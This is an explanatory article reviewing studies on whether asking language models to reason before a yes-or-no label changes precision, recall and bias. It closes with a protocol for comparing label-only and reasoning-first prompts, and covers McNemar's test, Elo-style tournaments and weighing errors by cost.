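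The wording of the final question can affect the answers more than the reasoning does. In a small additional test, Hinrichs and colleagues changed only the question they asked after the reasoning. GPT-3.5 called 69% of the methods vulnerable when asked "Is the code vulnerable?" and 96% when asked "Can you find a vulnerability?" Precision was about 50% both times. Researchers who change the final question when they add reasoning can therefore mistake the question's effect for an effect of reasoning.

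Reasoning may not have helped because the methods often called other code that the prompt did not include. Hinrichs and colleagues looked at 40 GPT-3.5 replies that gave no clear verdict and found that 31 cited a need for more context. They also tried two later models built for code, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. Both still had an average precision of about 50% with and without the request to reason.

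### Tasks on which reasoning made a large difference

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found that reasoning had a large effect when models looked for grammatical features of the dialect in transcribed conversation.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* reports that, with the basic prompt, every model found nearly all of the features (macro recall between 0.92 and 0.99) but also flagged many that were not there (macro precision between 0.49 and 0.74).

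An older, specially trained classifier had an F1 of 0.73. Gemini-flash scored higher than that with reasoning and lower without it. Recall was so high in both conditions that the gain must have come mainly from precision. Since there was little or no loss of recall, reasoning made the model better able to distinguish yes cases from no cases, not just more cautious about answering yes.

A second prompt, designed to reduce the false reports, raised precision by a further 0.08 to 0.11. Gemini-flash's recall fell by no more than 0.04, with or without reasoning, so the prompt clearly improved its results. GPT-mini's recall fell by 0.17, which offset the gain in precision and left F1 almost unchanged.

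How much reasoning helps can also depend on how well the prompt defines the categories. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) had four models classify messages that people wrote during economics experiments. In one task, the models decided whether a player's statement was a promise or empty talk. In two others, they rated how many steps ahead a player was thinking, using a scale of levels from game theory. The prompt contained either a one-line description of the categories or the full codebook of instructions that the human annotators had used.

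The table gives GPT 5.4's accuracy without worked examples. The figures with reasoning, at the high setting, follow from the published differences.

| Task | One-line description | Full codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Promise or empty talk | 73.2% → 82.7% | 74.2% → 73.0% |
| Levels of thinking, voting game | 47.4% → 35.9% | 81.3% → 82.5% |
| Levels of thinking, coordination games | 49.6% → 69.3% | 81.0% → 81.0% |

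With the full codebook, reasoning made no significant difference to GPT 5.4's performance on any task. With the one-line description, it helped on two tasks and hurt on the third. The levels in that third task are technical terms, and without their definitions, reasoning may lead the model further from the intended meaning. Reasoning helped the three smaller models more, raising their accuracy on promises by 6.5 to 9.4 percentage points even with the full codebook.

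Worked examples improved accuracy more than reasoning did. With reasoning turned off, adding the 21 examples from the promise codebook raised GPT 5.4's accuracy from 74.2% to 88.2%. Çelebi and Penczynski tested only messages on which two human annotators had agreed, so these results may not hold for ambiguous ones. Their main measure is accuracy, which can't show whether the models labeled more or fewer messages as promises when they reasoned.

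### What separates the tasks

The results for which both precision and recall are known fall into four groups. In the dialect study, reasoning improved the ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. It made GPT-3.5 more cautious about calling code vulnerable when the question was direct, and Llama-3-8B more cautious about calling text unsafe. It made GPT-3.5 less cautious when the question was reversed, and Llama-3-8B less cautious when detecting hallucinations. It made no clear difference on the economic news.

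Reasoning may correct whichever error is more common to begin with, but this explanation fits only some of the results. In the dialect study, the models started with many false reports and few misses, and precision improved. In hallucination detection, Llama-3-8B started with many misses, and recall improved. On the economic news, Gemma 3 started with 58 false positives and 60 misses, so there was no obvious imbalance to correct. Two other results contradict the explanation. Llama-3-8B already missed more unsafe texts than it wrongly flagged, and reasoning made it miss more. GPT-3.5 already flagged too much code on the reversed questions, and reasoning made it flag more.

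The content of the prompt and the item is a better guide to whether reasoning helps, though the evidence comes from only a few tasks. Reasoning can't recover code that the prompt leaves out, and it adds little for a strong model when the codebook already spells out the categories. It helps more when the item contains the relevant facts but the model tends to overlook or misread them. The dialect task seems to fit this description, since a sentence either contains a grammatical feature or doesn't, and a model can check its first impression against the words.

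## How to compare models with and without reasoning

When a prompt asks two models for only the answer, one may comply while the other writes out its reasoning first. Any difference in their results could then come from the reasoning, not from the models' underlying ability. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons between step-by-step reasoning and a direct answer. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer.

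In one experiment, 29 open-weight models each answered the same questions in three conditions. In the first, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the second, it asked for only the final answer, which gives a *requested* answer. In the third, the experimenters wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which gives a *forced* answer. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks), with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates per benchmark.

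On average, 43% of requested answers to the mathematics questions were longer than 16 tokens. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. These long answers often contained reasoning, which raised their accuracy. On MATH-500, 38.0% of them were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of step-by-step answers to the same questions.

Suppose that a share w of a model's requested answers contain reasoning and are as accurate as its step-by-step answers (C), while the rest are only as accurate as its forced answers (F). Then:

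requested accuracy = (1 − w)F + wC

gain from reasoning over requested answers = (1 − w)(C − F)

Two invented models show what this can do to a comparison:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of forced answers | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 80% |
| Requested answers that contain reasoning | 80% | 0% |
| Accuracy of requested answers | 72% | 60% |
| Gain over forced answers | 40 points | 20 points |
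| Gain over requested answers | 8 points | 20 points |

When answers are requested, Model A performs better than the other model without reasoning and gains less from reasoning. Both comparisons reverse when answers are forced.

In the real data, switching from requested to forced answers changed which model gained more from step-by-step reasoning in about a fifth of all model pairs (18% on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500). Switching between two prompt templates did so in only 4% to 8% of pairs. The most accurate model, Qwen4-Max, gave long answers to 79% of 398 MATH-500 questions even with its reasoning mode off. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. Since 21% of its requested answers were not long, the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points over requested answers, close to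 the measured 2.7. The formula did not work on a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, because many answers there are long names, which makes length a poor sign of reasoning.

The best baseline depends on the purpose. A team that will ask its model for only the answer should test it that way. Forcing the answer comes closer to removing the reasoning, but it can change the answers in other ways. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote out its working on MATH-500, yet 50.7% of its forced answers were correct, compared with 36.2% of its requested ones.

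### Yes-or-no questions

Most of these benchmarks ask for a number or a short phrase, and yes-or-no questions lead to less unrequested reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with thinking turned off or, for one model, at its minimum. These are the shares of replies that contained visible reasoning:

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, plus an instruction not to reason |
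|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The content of the question also affects whether a model reasons with thinking off. When Lei and colleagues turned mathematics problems into yes-or-no questions about a proposed answer, Qwen3-32B still reasoned in 36.9% of its replies with thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) attributes such reasoning partly to training. A revised training recipe cut occurrences of words such as "wait" in a model's non-reasoning answers to MATH-500 from 5,917 to 522.

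Forcing the answer lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Across the four models that Lei and colleagues tested this way, average accuracy was 83.9% with thinking off and 74.7% with a forced opening. Instructing the models not to reason removed nearly all visible reasoning but left accuracy at 83.9%, so the nine-point loss probably comes from the forced opening itself. Some models left the answer box empty or unclosed, and the scoring ignored any later correction. For yes-or-no classification, firmly asking for the label without reasoning may be the better baseline, provided the researcher counts the replies that contain reasoning anyway.

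### When reasoning helps a judge

Running the same model with reasoning on and off avoids many of the differences between models. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3 models of three sizes, which picked the better of two responses. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code, but it helped little on safety and general knowledge, where it sometimes lowered accuracy. After reading individual cases, Zhang and colleagues concluded that reasoning helps when the model has to check steps, adds nothing when the better response is obvious, and hurts when it brings in irrelevant considerations.

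They then trained a small neural network to decide, from the question and the two responses, whether the judge should reason. On data similar to the network's training data, the judge was at least as accurate as when it always reasoned, at about half the computing cost. The potential saving varies by task, because reasoning used 11.2 times as many tokens as a direct verdict on one dataset and 3.4 times as many on another.

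Removing a judge's explanation has less predictable effects on its consistency. The judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. A pair counted as inconsistent if the verdict didn't reverse when the order did. The table gives the share of inconsistent pairs for five of the 13 judges, with and without an explanation before the verdict.

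| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |

Without explanations, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easier pairs and seven on the harder ones. The paper interprets this to mean that weaker judges need the explanation and the strongest can do without it. But the three judges that improved most on the harder pairs (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1) were among the five least consistent when they gave explanations.

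A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, since one that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent. Some of the judges, such as DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned even when told not to explain their answers.

### Why one run is not enough

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, asking each question 25 times per prompt. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have since been replaced, so the size of the effects may no longer apply. The way reasoning affected repeated answers is still a useful warning.

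Asking the five models without built-in reasoning to think step by step generally raised their average accuracy, by 13.5 points in Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But three of the five, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, got a smaller share of questions right all 25 times. Meincke and colleagues attribute this drop to greater variability, which causes occasional errors on questions a model would otherwise get right.

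A small increase in the error rate can greatly reduce a model's chance of answering a question correctly in all 25 runs. If a model answers correctly 99% of the time and its runs are independent, it gets all 25 right with probability 0.99²⁵, or 78%. At 97%, the probability is 47%. A single run would rarely reveal the difference. Asking for a justification changed the average accuracy of the three models with built-in reasoning by about three points at most, raising it in two and lowering it in one.

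### A protocol for the comparison

The steps below are for comparing label-only, verdict-first and reasoning-first prompts on a yes-or-no task. All three prompts should use the same question and criteria.

1. Use the same items in every format. This keeps the prevalence constant and makes it possible to see which individual answers changed.
2. Record how the label-only answers were obtained, and how many of them ran long. Otherwise a model that reasons without being asked will seem to gain little from reasoning.
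3. Publish all four counts of the confusion matrix for each format. Readers can calculate precision, recall, d′ and c from them, but they can't recover the counts from an F1 score.
4. Report the yes-rate over all items, next to the share of items for which yes is correct. A higher yes-rate is a bias only if it moves away from that share.
5. Count unreadable replies separately, and distinguish a missing verdict from a correct verdict in the wrong format. On BIG-Bench Hard, showing the models five example questions with only their answers seemed to raise the accuracy of requested answers by 21.7 points in the data of Ariel and colleagues. When the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, the gain was 1.4 points.
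6. Ask the question in both directions, as in the earlier tests for yes and no biases, to tell a change in how the model judges the items from a new lean toward yes or no.
7. Replace yes and no with neutral labels, and let each label stand for yes half the time. A shift that disappears with the new labels was probably a preference for a word.
8. Take several samples per item, and report how much they vary. Two label-only runs show how many answers change when the format stays the same.
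9. Where token probabilities are available, compare recall at several false positive rates. Two formats can differ at the default threshold and still rank the items equally well. (Averaging the scores from the two formats is another option to test.)

Three formats, two question directions, two sets of labels and five samples come to 60 replies per item, or 12,000 for 200 items. A team with a smaller budget could reverse the question and change the labels for only a random subset of items.

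### Testing whether the answers shifted

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with a label-only prompt and again with a reasoning-first prompt. Its answer changes from no to yes on 35 questions and from yes to no on 15. That is a net gain of 20 yes answers, so the yes-rate rises by 10 percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, looks only at the 50 items that changed. If the format had no effect on the yes-rate, a change in either direction would be equally likely, so about 25 items should have moved each way. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

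(35 − 15)² / 50 = 8.0

If the format made no difference, a value this large would have a probability of about 0.005. The exact calculation, which treats each change as a fair coin toss, gives about 0.007. Pairing the answers makes the test more sensitive. If the yes-rates of 50% and 60% had come from two separate sets of 200 items, the probability would be about 0.04.

Random variation between runs tends to add changes equally in both directions, so it is more likely to hide a shift than to create one. Related items are a bigger problem, because the test assumes independent items. In Farrag's code reviews, for example, the counts of changed answers include several models' judgments of the same programs, so applying the formula directly to those counts would overstate the certainty.

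The test shows that the answers shifted but doesn't measure whether they improved, because the same 35 and 15 changes could have very different effects on accuracy. In this table, the correct answer is yes for 100 items and no for the other 100.

| | Yes is correct: no → yes | Yes is correct: yes → no | No is correct: no → yes | No is correct: yes → no | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
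| Better | 30 | 5 | 5 | 10 | +15 points |
| Same | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Worse | 10 | 10 | 25 | 5 | −10 points |

To test whether accuracy improved, a researcher can apply the same formula to the number of answers that changed from wrong to right and the number that changed from right to wrong. The first row has 40 and 10 such answers, which gives 18.0. The second has 25 of each, which gives 0. A rise in accuracy may come only from a better-placed threshold, so the researcher also needs to compare d′ or scores.

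### Ranking items without token probabilities

Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities, which leaves evaluators with a plain yes or no and no threshold to adjust. Evaluators can score each item by its share of yes answers over repeated samples, but ten samples allow only 11 different scores. Yoon and colleagues developed a method that instead ranks the items through a tournament.

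Instead of asking whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, the prompt shows two sentences and asks which is more acceptable. Each sentence has an Elo rating, the type of score used for chess players, that starts near 1,000. Before a comparison between items A and B, the expected chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

and after the comparison the rating of A changes as follows:

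new rating of A = old rating of A + 32 × (result − P)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If both sentences start at 1,000, P is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. A sentence rated 1,100 has a 64% chance of beating one rated 1,000, so it gains 11.5 points if it wins and drops 20.5 if it loses.

In each round, every item is in about one comparison, so a round takes roughly as much computation as classifying all the items once. Yoon and colleagues tried several ways of pairing the items. Random pairing worked surprisingly well, and the quality of the ranking leveled off after 10 to 20 rounds. For 200 items, 15 rounds means 1,500 comparisons. The final ratings serve as scores, and a few labeled items are enough to set a threshold on them.

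With the tournament, F1 on the grammar task rose from 0.671 to 0.866 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.895 to 0.910 for GPT-4o-mini. On a task about claims from clinical trials, it rose from 0.502 to 0.667 for Llama and from 0.701 to 0.753 for GPT-4o-mini. These gains are inflated because the researchers used the correct answers for the test items to choose the best round and threshold. Llama's original score on the grammar task was also very low. Answering yes to every sentence would have given an F1 of 0.82, because about 69% of the sentences were acceptable.

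The tournament prompts also asked for a choice followed by reasoning, whereas the original grammar prompt told the model not to explain. Some of the gain could therefore come from the request for reasons. To compare formats, a researcher should run a separate tournament for each on the same pairs of items, showing each pair in both orders because a judge may favor one position. In the judge-consistency study, Llama-3-8B failed to reverse its verdict in 76.2% of sampled pairs when the order changed. A tournament can show whether reasoning improves the ranking, but not whether it changes the yes-rate, because the model never answers yes or no.

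### Choosing a format by the cost of errors

Once the error rates are known, the choice of format depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Yoon and colleagues contrast research on deaths outside hospitals, where missing a case is a serious error, with recruitment for a clinical trial, where wrongly including someone is worse.

Llama-3-8B's safety verdicts, from the tests by Chegini and colleagues, provide a worked example. With reasoning, the model's recall fell from 69.5% to 52.3%, and its false positive rate fell from 12.9% to 5.3%. For 1,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe, the expected results are:

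| | Missed unsafe messages | Safe messages blocked | Cost if a miss is 2 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 30.5 | 116.1 | 177 | 421 |
| Reasoning-first | 47.7 | 47.7 | 143 | 525 |

Compared with the label-only prompt, reasoning misses 17.2 more unsafe messages but wrongly blocks 68.4 fewer safe ones. The two formats are therefore equally good when a miss is about four times as bad as a wrongly blocked message. Reasoning is better if a miss is only twice as bad, and the label-only prompt is better if it is ten times as bad. If only 1% of messages were unsafe, the two would be equally good when a miss was about 44 times as bad.

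This comparison assumes that the team has to accept the model's ordinary answers. If the team can set a threshold on the label-only scores, it may not need reasoning. Llama-3-8B's d′ was almost the same in both formats. If the scores follow the equal-spread model, a stricter label-only threshold with a false positive rate of 5.3% would catch about 51% of unsafe messages, compared with 52.3% for reasoning.
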